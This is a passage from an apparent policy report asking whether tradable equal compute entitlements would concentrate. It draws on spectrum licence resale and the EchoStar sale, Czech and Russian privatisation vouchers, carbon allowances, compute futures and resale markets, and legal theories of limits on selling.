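The FCC also uses a test based on the HHI, which flags a market if a deal would push the HHI above 2,800 and raise it by at least 100, or would raise it by at least 250 from any level. But the FCC calculates this HHI from carriers' shares of customers, so buying a rival's licences without its customers doesn't change it, and the FCC skips the test for such deals.

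### EchoStar's licences

The most recent test of this system began in 2020, when T-Mobile bought Sprint and cut the number of national networks from four to three. To replace Sprint, the government had Dish take over Boost Mobile, a prepaid brand, and commit to building a fourth network. Dish and its affiliates spent more than \$13 billion on that network between 2020 and 2025, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the bankruptcy that followed.

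Boost fell from 9.4 million subscribers in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2% of American mobile connections. Only 1.3 million of them used Dish's own network, and the rest used capacity that it rented from AT&T and T-Mobile. The licences that EchoStar later agreed to sell cover about 115 MHz, roughly a tenth of all suitable spectrum, so its share of spectrum was far higher than its share of mobile connections.

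In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke the licences after SpaceX complained that Dish barely used them. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concluded that Carr had "essentially forced" EchoStar to sell. EchoStar had also missed interest payments and sold partly under pressure from its lenders.

EchoStar (2025) valued its agreement to sell licences to AT&T at \$22.65 billion and its first such agreement with SpaceX at \$19 billion. It later agreed to sell SpaceX more licences for \$2.6 billion in SpaceX stock. The FCC approved the sales to both companies in May 2026. AT&T completed its purchase on 28 July, receiving 30 MHz in the 3.45 GHz band and 20 MHz in the 600 MHz band, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*. SpaceX's 65 MHz will pass through a trust,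 with the final transfer expected around 30 November 2027.

AT&T's purchase shows how little the screen restricts. It takes the company past a third of the spectrum below 1 GHz in 354 local markets, where 65% of Americans live. AT&T's share in those markets averages 37% and reaches 54%, or 110 of the 204 MHz, at its highest. Across all frequencies, AT&T passes a third in only ten markets, with less than 1% of the population. The FCC approved the deal in every market, mainly because T-Mobile and Verizon also have a lot of spectrum and customers there.

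Most of the people who built the fourth network are still waiting to be paid. EchoStar's wireless subsidiary told thousands of contractors and landlords that it no longer had to honour their contracts, and filed for bankruptcy on 30 June. *FCC approves \$40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (Capacity, 2026) puts the unpaid tower contracts at more than \$9 billion. The FCC approved the sale on condition that EchoStar set aside \$2.4 billion for firms that had worked on the network. In July the FCC had to rule out using that fund to repay \$8.8 billion that one EchoStar subsidiary had lent another. *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks* (Neenan, 2026) reports that a judge extended mediation with the tower companies to 18 November.

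*EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Boost lost another 182,000 subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, leaving it with nearly 7.2 million. It now depends on AT&T's masts. A federal judge has released Dish from its promise to run a national network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

### Idle airwaves or lost competitors

Supporters of resale can point out that Dish's 3.45 GHz licences were idle and that AT&T was using those frequencies by November 2025, before the FCC had approved the sale. More spectrum lets a network carry more traffic without more masts. Economists have estimated that customers gained at least ten times as much each year from the cellular licences of the 1980s as the carriers earned in profit. The lottery winners also sold to companies that built networks.

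Critics reply that the market now has fewer networks. Sprint is gone and Dish has given up its network. In 2025 and 2026 the FCC also let UScellular, a large regional carrier, sell spectrum to all three national carriers. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, told the FCC that this accumulation makes it harder for its members to serve their own markets. Two advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, argued that the AT&T sale conflicted with Congress's instruction to avoid undue concentration of licences. But they conceded that AT&T was a better buyer than its two rivals if the spectrum was going to a large carrier.

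The FCC answered that EchoStar had never mattered much to competition, and that the price index for mobile service fell by 3.6% in the year to March 2026. The first point is fair, given EchoStar's 1.2% share, but the price drop is weak evidence. Prices might have fallen faster with a working fourth network, and one year is too short to show what happens once that network has gone.

SpaceX may rebuild the fourth network by buying licences. The Justice Department ordered T-Mobile to sell 800 MHz licences after the Sprint merger, and the FCC (2026) noted that they went underused for years while T-Mobile looked for a buyer. Grain Management, an investment firm, acquired them, and in October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy them for a reported \$8 billion, according to CircleID's *SpaceX Agrees to Acquire Nationwide 800 MHz Spectrum for Starlink Mobile*. SpaceX said the purchase would let it become a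 major mobile carrier because those frequencies reach inside buildings, according to CBS News' *SpaceX says Starlink is set to become a "major mobile carrier"*. If it succeeds, resale will have brought in a competitor that three decades of discounts for small firms did not. But SpaceX is one of the richest companies in the world, and it had to spend around \$30 billion on licences before it could offer a complete service.

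### What replaces adjacency in compute

A training run needs linked chips much as a phone network needs adjoining licences. Chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, so a laboratory wants them in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. A hundred thousand chips in one cluster can train a model that would take too long to train on the same number scattered across a thousand offices.

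A run that uses 100,000 H100s for three months takes about 219 million chip-hours. At 21 chip-hours each, that is the yearly share of about ten million people.

A phone company that wants to cover Massachusetts must deal with whoever holds the Cape Cod licence, but a laboratory could buy compute entitlements from any ten million of the world's 8.2 billion people. No individual seller could hold out for a high price by selling last. A compute market could therefore concentrate much faster than spectrum did, and the sellers would get less of the gain. Only a broker that had collected a large fraction of all entitlements would have the bargaining power of the last licence holder.

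Laboratories also need those hours delivered on linked machines. If the law let holders redeem entitlements only at ordinary data centres, a few hundred chips at a time, the entitlements would be of little use for large training runs. If it let holders combine entitlements on the largest clusters, the companies that run those clusters would decide who could train there, much as Sprint controlled a network that ran on schools' licences.

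The comparison with spectrum mostly fails for running finished models. Each person's question can be processed separately, so two servers in different countries can answer questions about as well as two in the same building. Scale still helps, because the largest models need dozens of linked chips to run at all, and an operator with steady traffic can process many requests together and keep its chips busy. But those savings stop growing far below the size of a training cluster. A cooperative of a few thousand people could plausibly pool enough entitlements to run an open model efficiently, but it could not build a national phone network or train a leading model.

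## Privatisation vouchers: equal shares for every citizen

Privatisation vouchers are closer to an equal compute entitlement than fishing quotas, carbon allowances or radio licences, which mostly went to companies or to people already in the business. In the early 1990s several post-communist governments gave each citizen the same claim on state-owned industry, and people could later trade the shares they got for it. Many Russians sold the vouchers themselves. Czechs were not allowed to, and most handed theirs to investment funds. In both countries a small group of people soon controlled companies that were meant to belong to all citizens.

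### How the Czech auctions worked

In 1992 every adult resident of Czechoslovakia could buy a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, a little under a third of an average month's wage. *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) reports 8.57 million buyers, most of those eligible. They could use the points to bid for shares in 1,491 companies, whose combined book value was about 35,000 crowns per buyer. They could bid directly or give their points to one of more than 400 private investment funds, which bid on their behalf and gave them shares in the fund.

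The government held five rounds of bidding. In the first, 100 points bought three shares in any company. Suppose a company had 30,000 shares on offer. If investors asked for 20,000, they got them, and the rest went into the next round at a lower price. If they asked for 33,000, individuals got everything they had bid for and the funds shared what was left. If they asked for more than 37,500, 25% more than were on offer, everybody got their points back and the price rose. By December investors had taken 93% of the shares.

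Individuals who did their own bidding were not at a disadvantage against the funds. The funds hurried to spend their points, and Svejnar and Singer found that patient individuals benefited when prices fell later. But most people left the bidding to funds. Funds received 72% of all points, and in a survey table titled *Participation in Voucher Privatization*, 57% of first-wave participants had given them every point they had.

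Every participant started with the same 1,000 points, but a few management companies decided how to spend many of them. *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) cites a calculation that ten companies received 67% of the points that went to funds, or 48% of all points. In the second wave, which the Czech Republic held alone from 1994 after Czechoslovakia split, the ten largest managers controlled about a third of the points.

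### How managers controlled companies they barely owned

The citizens owned the funds, the funds owned shares in companies, and a separate management company ran each fund under contract. No fund could own more than 20% of a company, which was rarely enough to overhaul the business but brought board seats and influence over whom the company traded with. Kocenda and Svejnar's *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization* reports that funds swapped large blocks of shares in 1995 and 1996, often off the exchange, and that many evaded the 20% limit through mergers. Managers could also sell the management business. Creditanstalt, an Austrian bank, sold its fund-management business to the largest private bank in the Czech Republic, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

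Managers could charge up to 2% of a fund's value per year. If a manager's hard work made a company worth \$100 more, the fund's 20% stake would gain \$20, and the manager would earn 40 cents more in fees each year. If he instead got the company to give \$100 of goods to a firm he owned, he would gain \$100 and lose 40 cents a year in fees. In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, Ellerman (1998) calculates the extra fee from a \$100 rise in company value using a 30% stake and a 3% fee, and gets 90 cents.

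Czechs called this kind of theft tunnelling, as if someone had dug a passage under the company and carried its assets out. The people who control a company or fund move its wealth to themselves at the other owners' expense, often without breaking the letter of the law. Weiss and Nikitin (1998), in *Performance of Czech Companies by Ownership Structure*, list several methods. In one, a fund promised to deliver securities, deliberately failed to do so, and paid a large fine that ended up with its manager. In another, a fund sold securities to a buyer who had up to 30 years to pay, and who resold them, handed out the money and declared bankruptcy.

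Members had little defence. They could not redeem their fund shares, only sell them to someone else at a steep discount. Voting by proxy required a notary. One large shareholder removed the managers of a fund called Trend, but it was almost empty by the time the new managers took over.

Weiss and Nikitin point out that fund managers had a reason to behave well in 1993, because they wanted to attract voucher points for new funds in the second wave. That reason disappeared once the government had no more vouchers to hand out.

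Researchers disagree about how common tunnelling was. Šuterová compared the share prices of 149 funds with an index of the Prague stock exchange. Most funds followed the market, and 27 had a link to fraud, so she concludes that tunnelling was the exception. But the index consisted of companies in which the funds were major owners, so a manager who stripped those companies would have lowered both the fund's share price and the index. Her sample also leaves out funds that never traded publicly. Her result shows that most fund members did about as well as other owners of Czech shares, but it doesn't rule out that managers robbed them. In *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, Cull, Matesova and Shirley found evidence of asset stripping in privatised Czech firms and of managers who borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying.

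### Russia's tradable vouchers

Russia sold a voucher to everyone who wanted one, for a fee of about five cents. Some 144 million people received one, with a face value of 10,000 roubles or about \$25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. The street price fell 60% below face value within two months. It then rose from a low of 3,600 roubles in summer 1993 to nearly 50,000 in March 1994. Inflation accounts for much of that, but the price in dollars also rose, from under \$10 in the first half of 1993 to more than \$20 in November.

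Shortly before the vouchers expired in mid-1994, The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reported on a poll of 1,201 people. Thirty percent had sold their vouchers, 28% had invested them in a fund and 18% had bought shares in a company, usually the one they worked for. Another 12% had given the voucher away and 12% had done nothing with it.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) calculate in *Privatizing Russia* that, at auction prices, the whole of Russian industry was worth only \$5 billion to \$10 billion. That was about \$100 per manufacturing employee, compared with \$100,000 in the United States. At those prices, ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 workers and a lot of land in Moscow, was worth \$16 million, and a Moscow hotel with 154 workers was worth half as much.

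Boycko and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains why ordinary Russians sold their vouchers for the price of a meal. If the shares had been such a bargain, other buyers should have pushed the price up, since foreigners were free to bid and rich Russians had moved perhaps \$15 billion out of the country in 1992. Boycko and colleagues argue that buyers expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99% of each company's value before outside shareholders saw any of it. If so, the price was fair for a share of what would be left. The jump in voucher prices in late 1993, after President Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament, fits this explanation, though the 99% is only a rough estimate because nobody knew what the factories were worth.

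Most of the equity was not sold in the voucher auctions. In 78% of companies, the workers chose a plan that let staff buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid, and the average auction then sold about 22% of a company. Two surveys covering 55 firms found that managers and workers ended up with 61% to 70% of the shares on average. In one survey, the managers themselves had about 17%, but many also controlled how their workers voted.

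Outsiders who wanted influence bought vouchers in bulk and used them to bid for blocks of shares. At ZIL, 30% of the company was on offer, and seven investors who seemed to have business ties with one another took 28%. Investment funds mattered less in Russia than in Czechoslovakia, as this comparison of their shares of all points or vouchers issued shows. The Russian figures come from Fitzsimmons (2002), in *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance*.

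| | Czechoslovakia, 1992 | Russia, 1992–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Could people sell the voucher itself? | No | Yes |
| Placed with investment funds | 72% | 23% |
| Placed with the largest funds or managers | 48% (ten managers) | 12% (fifty funds) |
| Who gained most control | Fund managers | Company managers |

People often confuse Russia's voucher stage with the loans-for-shares auctions, which began more than a year after the vouchers expired. In late 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its stakes in some large companies, including the oil company Yukos, as security. It did not repay, and the banks sold the stakes, mostly to firms they were connected to. Those auctions used no vouchers, so they are evidence about corrupt sales of state property, not about what happens when people can trade an equal claim.

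### Why equal holders lost control

The usual explanation for why people sold is that they needed cash, but the evidence for this is weaker than one would expect. Russians who sold told pollsters that they distrusted the investments on offer. In the Czech survey, 53% of participants had sold none of their shares. *Test of Permanent Income Hypothesis on Czech Voucher Privatization*, using survey data, found that people had cashed in and spent only a small part of what they received. Czechs lost control of the companies without selling their shares, so a ban on sales, such as the one on shares in Alaska Native corporations, would not have protected them.

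Ordinary citizens didn't know what the shares were worth, but neither did professional investors. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) estimate in *Voucher privatization* that a Russian company's market value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 100 times its book value. Fewer than 2% of bidders named a maximum price, and even the large investors usually didn't. Insiders did know, and managers at the Moscow hotel disguised its name before the auction, apparently so that they could buy the shares cheaply themselves.

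A larger part of the explanation is that acting on one small holding costs more than the holder could recover. Suppose a fund has 100,000 members and its manager steals \$5 million, so each member loses \$50. A \$100,000 lawsuit would be well worth it if the members split the cost, at \$1 each, but nobody sues because no member would spend \$100,000 to recover \$50.

Stronger legal protection would have lowered that cost, and there is some evidence that it helped. Šuterová found that the pattern of returns changed for most funds in 1998, when the Czech parliament tightened the law on them. Returns rose relative to the market and prices became less volatile. Other things also changed that year, so the timing is only suggestive.

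In Russia, ownership became concentrated mostly because of the initial allocation. Citizens held equal vouchers, but together the vouchers were a claim on only about a fifth of the typical company.

### Speed, and whether scattered owners would have done better

Boycko and colleagues, who advised the Russian government on its voucher programme, defend vouchers mainly on political grounds. They argue that selling a few companies a month would have taken a century, and that managers were stealing state assets in the meantime. Few citizens had savings, so in quick cash sales the companies would have gone to former officials, criminals and foreigners, which voters would not accept. Vouchers also made the policy hard to reverse. When a less reformist government took office in January 1993, it could not stop the programme without making 144 million vouchers worthless.

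They also defend the right to sell vouchers. Poor people could sell theirs for cash at once, and a legal market gave them a better price than the black markets that arose where trade was banned.

The argument about speed has held up less well. Kocenda and Svejnar observe that Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic privatised quickly and then shrank or grew slowly, while China, Poland and Slovenia privatised slowly and grew fast. These countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question, but it doesn't support the view that speed was worth its drawbacks.

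It is also unclear whether Czech companies would have done better if ownership had stayed scattered. Weiss and Nikitin found that companies improved when ownership became more concentrated, but only if the large owners were not investment funds. Kočenda and Svejnar also linked concentrated ownership to better results in 1996–99, but found that foreign owners raised profits and sales while domestic private owners did no better than the state. Kočenda (2003), using data on voucher-privatised firms from the same years, found no overall link between concentration and performance. The studies disagree about concentration itself, but two of them found that results depended heavily on who the large owner was.

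### Equal carbon allowances for individuals

Nobody has run a large scheme that gives people equal carbon allowances. The best-known trial ran in Lahti, Finland, between May and December 2020. About 350 people regularly used a phone app that measured their journeys and deducted the emissions from a weekly allowance, according to Forum Vies Mobiles' *Lahti the first carbon rationing experiment applied to local journeys*. Those who stayed within their allowance earned rewards such as bus tickets and vouchers for local shops.

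City of Lahti's *CitiCAP key results and conclusions* reports that 36% of respondents said they had cut their travel emissions and 79% understood the scheme by the end. The first figure is hard to interpret because the pandemic cut public transport use in the city by up to 80%. The answers also come from small groups of volunteers, and some users admitted to cheating for prizes.

The Lahti trial provides almost no evidence about concentration. Taking part was voluntary, and the city preferred rewards to penalties, so heavy drivers had little reason to buy other people's allowances. The trial does suggest that people like the equal starting point, since 91% of those surveyed thought the city's way of allocating allowances was fair.

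### What would differ for compute

A Czech citizen who kept a tiny fraction of a steelworks could only wait for a dividend, but a person with 21 chip-hours can use them if they can also get access to a good model. The holder therefore has an alternative to selling, and can find out what the hours are worth before deciding whether to sell.

Compute is also easier to price than a factory. Anybody can look up the hourly rental price of an H100, so a manager who sold pooled hours far below it would stand out. Smaller thefts would still be profitable. If a manager sold a million people's 21 million hours a year to a sister company for \$2.00 each when others would pay \$2.50, the manager's group would gain \$10.5 million a year and each person would lose \$10.50.

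The best protection against abuse by fund managers may be that people would receive new compute every year. Czech fund managers lost their reason to treat investors well once the last vouchers were gone, whereas managers of compute entitlements would have to keep attracting people's new allotments. This works only if people can leave, so a contract that locked in someone's annual share for decades would recreate the problem with the Czech funds.

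People would probably hand over their compute entitlements just as readily. Banks and insurers ran most of the largest Czech funds, partly because people already knew them. The familiar names in compute would be the AI and cloud companies, which are also the largest buyers. A company that managed people's entitlements and bought their compute would be representing the sellers while also being the buyer.

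## How compute is resold today

Companies already rent and resell chip time and bet on its price, and the terms of these deals show the obstacles tradable entitlements would face.

### Reserved, spot and rented machines

Most large customers reserve capacity by committing to a number of chips for months or years at a privately negotiated price. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer calling Amazon or CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to ask for a quote. The reservation usually stays with whoever signed it. According to the consultancy BCG, a customer who has reserved too much can do little except sell the time back to the original provider.

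Amazon is a partial exception. In 2012 it opened a marketplace where customers could sell the remaining months of some reservations to one another, for a 12% fee. Amazon decides which reservations qualify, and in 2024 it excluded those bought at a negotiated discount.

Spot capacity is a provider's unused capacity. It is cheap, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice, so the customer cannot resell it as guaranteed capacity. Amazon started selling it by auction in 2009 and later switched to prices based on longer-term supply and demand.

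A few newer marketplaces allow resale from the start. In *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, formvfunction describes SF Compute, which rents out clusters by the hour and lets customers resell what they don't use, and Compute Exchange, which runs periodic auctions. Suppose a customer books 1,000 chips for 30 days and finishes after 20. The remaining 240,000 chip-hours would be worth about \$630,000 at \$2.64 each, the typical H100 price in April 2026. Salmon argues that once such markets are liquid, any buyer could also sell, so customers will have many more places to buy from.

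BCG puts the hourly rent of an H100 at about \$8 in early 2024, \$1.96 in late 2025 and \$2.64 in April 2026. A person selling 21 chip-hours a year would have received \$168 at the first price, \$41 at the second and \$55 at the third.

Volumes are much harder to find. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, believes that private deals account for most of the value. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), it asked the public what proportion of compute changes hands at published prices. The request also cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provided \$430 billion to \$1.3 trillion of compute a year. Split equally among 8.2 billion people, that is \$52 to \$159 each.

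### Credits and tokens

Most people would probably receive an entitlement as a balance in an account, and the companies that issue such balances rarely let customers trade them. Amazon's terms for promotional cloud credits forbid holders to sell, rent or transfer them. OpenAI's prepaid credits expired after a year under its 2025 terms, and the company did not exchange them for money. It also barred customers from buying or selling API keys, the passwords that give software access to its models. (People trade keys and accounts anyway.)

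Under Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, a customer could build a product on Claude and sell it to anyone, but needed Anthropic's approval to resell access to Claude itself. A programmer who pays for a coding tool built on Claude is therefore buying resold compute, in a form that the programmer can't pass on.

Inference marketplaces such as OpenRouter resell tokens openly. They are the best public source of price data because they publish a price for each model and host, but buyers receive a model's response and have no claim left to resell. An entitlement issued on the usual terms for credits would not be tradable.

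### Renting out a home computer

Peer-to-peer networks let people sell time on machines they own. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose one in which a gateway sends small jobs to idle graphics cards, and they describe an early version called BeeNet. It charges 8 cents per million output tokens and pays the card's owner 70% of that, or 5.6 cents. Lin and Zhang assume a card that draws 350 watts and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 2.8 cents an hour. The owner's income then depends on how many tokens the card produces per second:

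| Tokens per second | Payment per hour | Electricity per hour | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 cents | 2.8 cents | −0.8 cents |
| 400 | 8.1 cents | 2.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1,600 | 32.3 cents | 2.8 cents | 29.5 cents |

A card that handles one request at a time loses money. It reaches higher speeds only by processing many requests together, and only the gateway can supply that many. The gateway therefore controls which owners earn anything, even if ownership of the machines is widely spread. New Zealand's fish receivers have similar control over who gets the yearly catch rights.

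Strangers can also cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Checking an answer takes about as much computing as producing it, so the network can't check them all. Lin and Zhang's solution is to hold back each worker's pay for a week and confiscate it if an audit finds cheating. Cheating on one job gains a worker at most that job's payment, while a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day risks losing 14,000 payments. If audits catch 90% of the cheating they examine, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This works only if audits almost never accuse honest workers, because each false accusation would cost them a week's pay.

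Owners can read the prompts they receive, so the network suits public data better than private data. Models must also be small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

### Futures on the price of compute

In 2026 several exchanges announced futures on compute. On 12 May, CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, announced a plan to create a compute futures market with Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip rental prices (Bloomberg, *CME to Create Futures Market for Computing Power Backing AI*, 2026).

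CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes two contracts, one for the H100 and one for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. Each covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month, and CME would list contracts for months up to three years ahead. The price follows a Silicon Data index of hourly rents for machines rented on demand, which excludes the largest cloud companies.

Suppose a start-up expects to rent one H100 next March and buys a March contract at \$2.50 an hour. If the index settles at \$3.00, the start-up receives \$365 (730 hours × \$0.50), which covers the extra rent. If it settles at \$2.00, the start-up pays \$365 but rents its chip more cheaply. Either way, its net cost is about \$2.50 an hour, provided its own rent moves with the index.

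These contracts pay out only in cash, unlike the carbon futures that banks sell to factories, so nobody delivers a chip. If every data centre is full in March, the start-up has \$365 but cannot rent a machine. A fund that bought contracts on a million chips would have a large bet on the price of compute but no say over who uses it. Futures can therefore concentrate gains and losses without concentrating ownership, control or use of compute.

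A large position still gives its holder a reason to move the index. A company holding 10,000 contracts, which cover 7.3 million chip-hours, gains \$730,000 for each 10 cents the index rises. The CFTC asked what would stop a provider from changing its posted prices, or moving capacity on or off a venue, while the index is being calculated. CME's index leaves out the largest clouds, which protects it from their posted prices but also excludes a large part of the market. DRW, a trading firm, backs Silicon Data, which raises a similar question about who has an interest in the index's level.

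CME's rivals have chosen different indexes. On 19 May, ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced cash-settled contracts on an index from Ornn that counts only completed transactions. In July, ICE (2026) announced a plan for contracts on a NATIVX index that adjusts for energy. BCG found that the price of the same chip on the same day can differ significantly between indexes.

CME planned to launch its compute futures on 5 October, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that it would not have approval by then. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November because of "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), and CME still described the launch as pending in mid-November. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported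 that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had complained about the delay in August because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. In September the government ordered Kalshi to withdraw that product on national security grounds, according to Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*.

For people with entitlements, the public price would be the most useful part, because they could see when a buyer's offer was too low. They could hardly use the contracts themselves, since one contract covers as many hours as 35 people's equal shares yield in a year. But a broker could promise a million people a fixed price for their next three years of allotments and sell futures to protect itself against a fall in prices. Futures would thus make long leases safer to offer, and Sprint came to control the schools' airwaves through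 long leases.

### Hours that expire

An unused chip-hour can't be saved for later. The CFTC notes that electricity can't be stored in large quantities either. A fund can bank carbon allowances, but to hold 1% of the world's compute it would have to rent about 200,000 H100s and leave them idle. At \$2.64 per chip-hour, that would cost \$4.6 billion a year and leave the fund with nothing to sell.

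Hoarding compute therefore means holding rights to future hours, which both standing shares and long reservations give. Buyers already do something like this with reservations. BCG reports that customers had committed to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before anyone built it. Some companies use as little as 5% of the chip clusters they rent or own, so at \$2.64 an hour they pay about \$53 for each hour of useful work. They do this because running short could keep a laboratory from building its next model, but their idle reservations still keep compute from everybody else.

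If holders could redeem their yearly allotment of 21 hours whenever they liked, and all of them waited until December, the issuer would need twelve times as many machines that month as it would if they spread their use evenly. To avoid this, it would have to give each hour an expiry date or make people queue.

### Chips that are not alike

H100-hours differ between providers, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. formvfunction lists the differences, including the connections between chips, the cooling, the charge for moving data out and the guarantees in the contract. Location also matters for some work, because a company whose data has to stay in Germany can't use a chip in Virginia.

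It is easy to measure the concentration of compute over too wide a market. Suppose ten providers each have 10% of the world's compute, so the HHI is 1,000. If each of five regions has only two of them, with equal capacity, a customer who can't move its work to another region faces an HHI of 5,000. Stewart and colleagues warned of the same problem with fishing quota.

An entitlement's value depends on how precisely it defines the compute. If the law promises only "one H100-hour", the issuer will deliver the cheapest hour that qualifies, probably at night, in a remote data centre, on a chip with slow connections. Futures exchanges deal with this problem in grain and oil by setting grades. Kalshi favours separate contracts for each type of chip over a universal unit (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). Separate contracts are more accurate but split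 the trade into smaller markets, each easier to dominate.

Most holders would not want to deal with any of this. formvfunction expects the medium-term winners to be companies that buy from many providers, take on the risk and sell a standard product. Entitlements would need the same service, which is another reason to expect people to hand control to an intermediary.

### A supply that keeps growing

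Whether rapid growth in the world's compute dilutes a buyer's position depends on what the share is a share of.

If the scheme gave people rights only to the machines that existed at the end of 2025, and one company bought every right, its share of the world's compute would fall to 1/27, or less than 4%, after three more years of compute tripling annually. If each share were instead a fixed fraction of whatever the scheme distributes that year, growth wouldn't dilute it. After the same three years, the company would still have every share, and each would yield 27 times as much compute.

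Giving each newborn a share would slowly dilute large holdings. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 1.6% of the world's population. If each received a new share and old shares passed to heirs or buyers, someone who bought 10% of all shares today would hold 7.3% in twenty years without selling any. This dilution would be a weak but steady check on concentration that no fishery in this comparison had.

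Growth in supply also makes prices risky. Anyone who agreed in early 2024 to pay \$8 an hour for two years of H100 time would have been paying four times the market rate by the end of 2025, and the seller would have done very well. Selling early is therefore not always a mistake when supply is growing, although a share whose yield triples each year could still gain value while the price of an hour falls.

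### What the issuer decides

The company that honours a compute entitlement decides what the holder gets, whereas a fishing quota allows the same catch whoever runs the processing plant. Lin and Zhang write that AI providers today set prices, quotas, which models are available and the terms of use.

Providers can change their terms quickly. When capacity ran short, they used to limit the number of requests, queue them or throttle the service. In spring 2026 several changed how they charge instead. Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of \$20 per seat plus a charge for each token, and OpenAI began charging for Codex by the token. BCG expects providers to charge more at busy times next.

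Suppose an entitlement gives its holder \$60 a year in credit with one company, whose model costs \$10 per million tokens. The credit buys 6 million tokens a year. If the company raises the price to \$15, the same \$60 buys only 4 million. Retiring a cheaper model or serving entitlement holders last could have much the same effect.

Control over transfers is at least as valuable. If the issuer allows sales only to itself or to buyers it approves, it faces little competition for the entitlements. In the earlier example with a thousand people, replacing ten competing buyers with one cut an ordinary person's income by more than a third.

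Competition would limit this power where customers can easily switch. BCG points out that a developer can often run a chatbot on Claude, GPT or an open model with similar results, which keeps prices close to the cost of the compute. So the most effective safeguard may be a right to redeem the entitlement with any provider, at a rate the law sets in units of compute. That right would do little for users who need the very best models, which few companies offer, or who have built their work around one company's tools. The CFTC thinks dominant companies may already have significant pricing power.

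### Public allotments that nobody may sell

Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that help small AI companies rent compute. A voucher typically pays part of the bill from an approved provider, and the rules generally bar the company from selling or transferring it. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025.

A ban of this kind stops open trade but can't fully stop the value of vouchers from changing hands. Say a voucher pays 30% of the bill, and a company rents a million yuan of compute. If the company and the provider agree to invoice two million, the subsidy rises from 300,000 to 600,000 yuan and they can split the extra 300,000. To catch this, the city would have to check how much compute the company used, as well as who holds the voucher.

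American academics get time on public supercomputers through ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation. They receive credits, which they can exchange for time on particular machines but not for cash. Credits they don't need are therefore worthless to them, but this also prevents anyone from buying up a department's allocation.

Users can bid against each other for compute without being able to cash out. *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes how Harvard allocated time on a single computer, the PDP-1. Each user had a budget in an artificial currency called yen, with larger budgets for more important projects. Users bid yen for future time slots, and the highest bidder won. Users got their yen back once the slot had passed, so spending them didn't reduce their later budgets.

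Suppose a professor has 100 yen and a student has 50. If the professor spreads the 100 evenly over three afternoon hours, the student can win one of them by bidding 34. The student can also get many hours for very little at night, when few others want the machine. Bidding shifts time towards the people who want it most, but each person's budget stays at the level the university set.

Sutherland reported that this also avoided the swings in use that monthly time allocations often cause. The system worked for a small group who all wanted the machine and whose projects the university could rank. Applied to a whole population, it would prevent anyone from accumulating other people's entitlements, but people with no computing work to run would get no income from it.

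## Limits on selling, and how well they have held

A limit on selling stops some trades that both sides want, so anyone who proposes a limit has to justify it. Lawyers and economists have offered several justifications since the 1970s, and these support quite different limits.

### Reasons to stop a willing seller

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, described three ways for the law to protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it and pay what a court thinks it is worth. Under inalienability, the owner may not sell it even to a willing buyer. The main reason they gave for inalienability is harm to people outside the sale. For example, a landowner who sells to a polluter makes nearby land less valuable. The neighbours might together pay the owner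 not to sell, but if there are many of them, each will wait for the others to pay. They also allowed for paternalism, including the kind that people choose for themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

Compute fits the polluter example fairly well, since a person who sells it bears almost none of the loss when compute becomes less widely held. But the example only justifies a ban on selling land to polluters. By the same reasoning, limits on compute sales should depend on the buyer, because a sale to a small hospital does little harm to others.

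Rose-Ackerman (1985), in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights*, considered limits that steer a benefit to a particular kind of person. In the nineteenth century the United States gave settlers free farmland if they lived on it and farmed it for five years, which discouraged people who only wanted land to resell. A scheme that gives everybody a compute entitlement would not need to keep out speculators at the start. She also discussed votes, which citizens may not sell because a market in votes would defeat the purpose of voting. That comparison is strong if compute will bring political power, but weak if compute turns out to be a utility like electricity.

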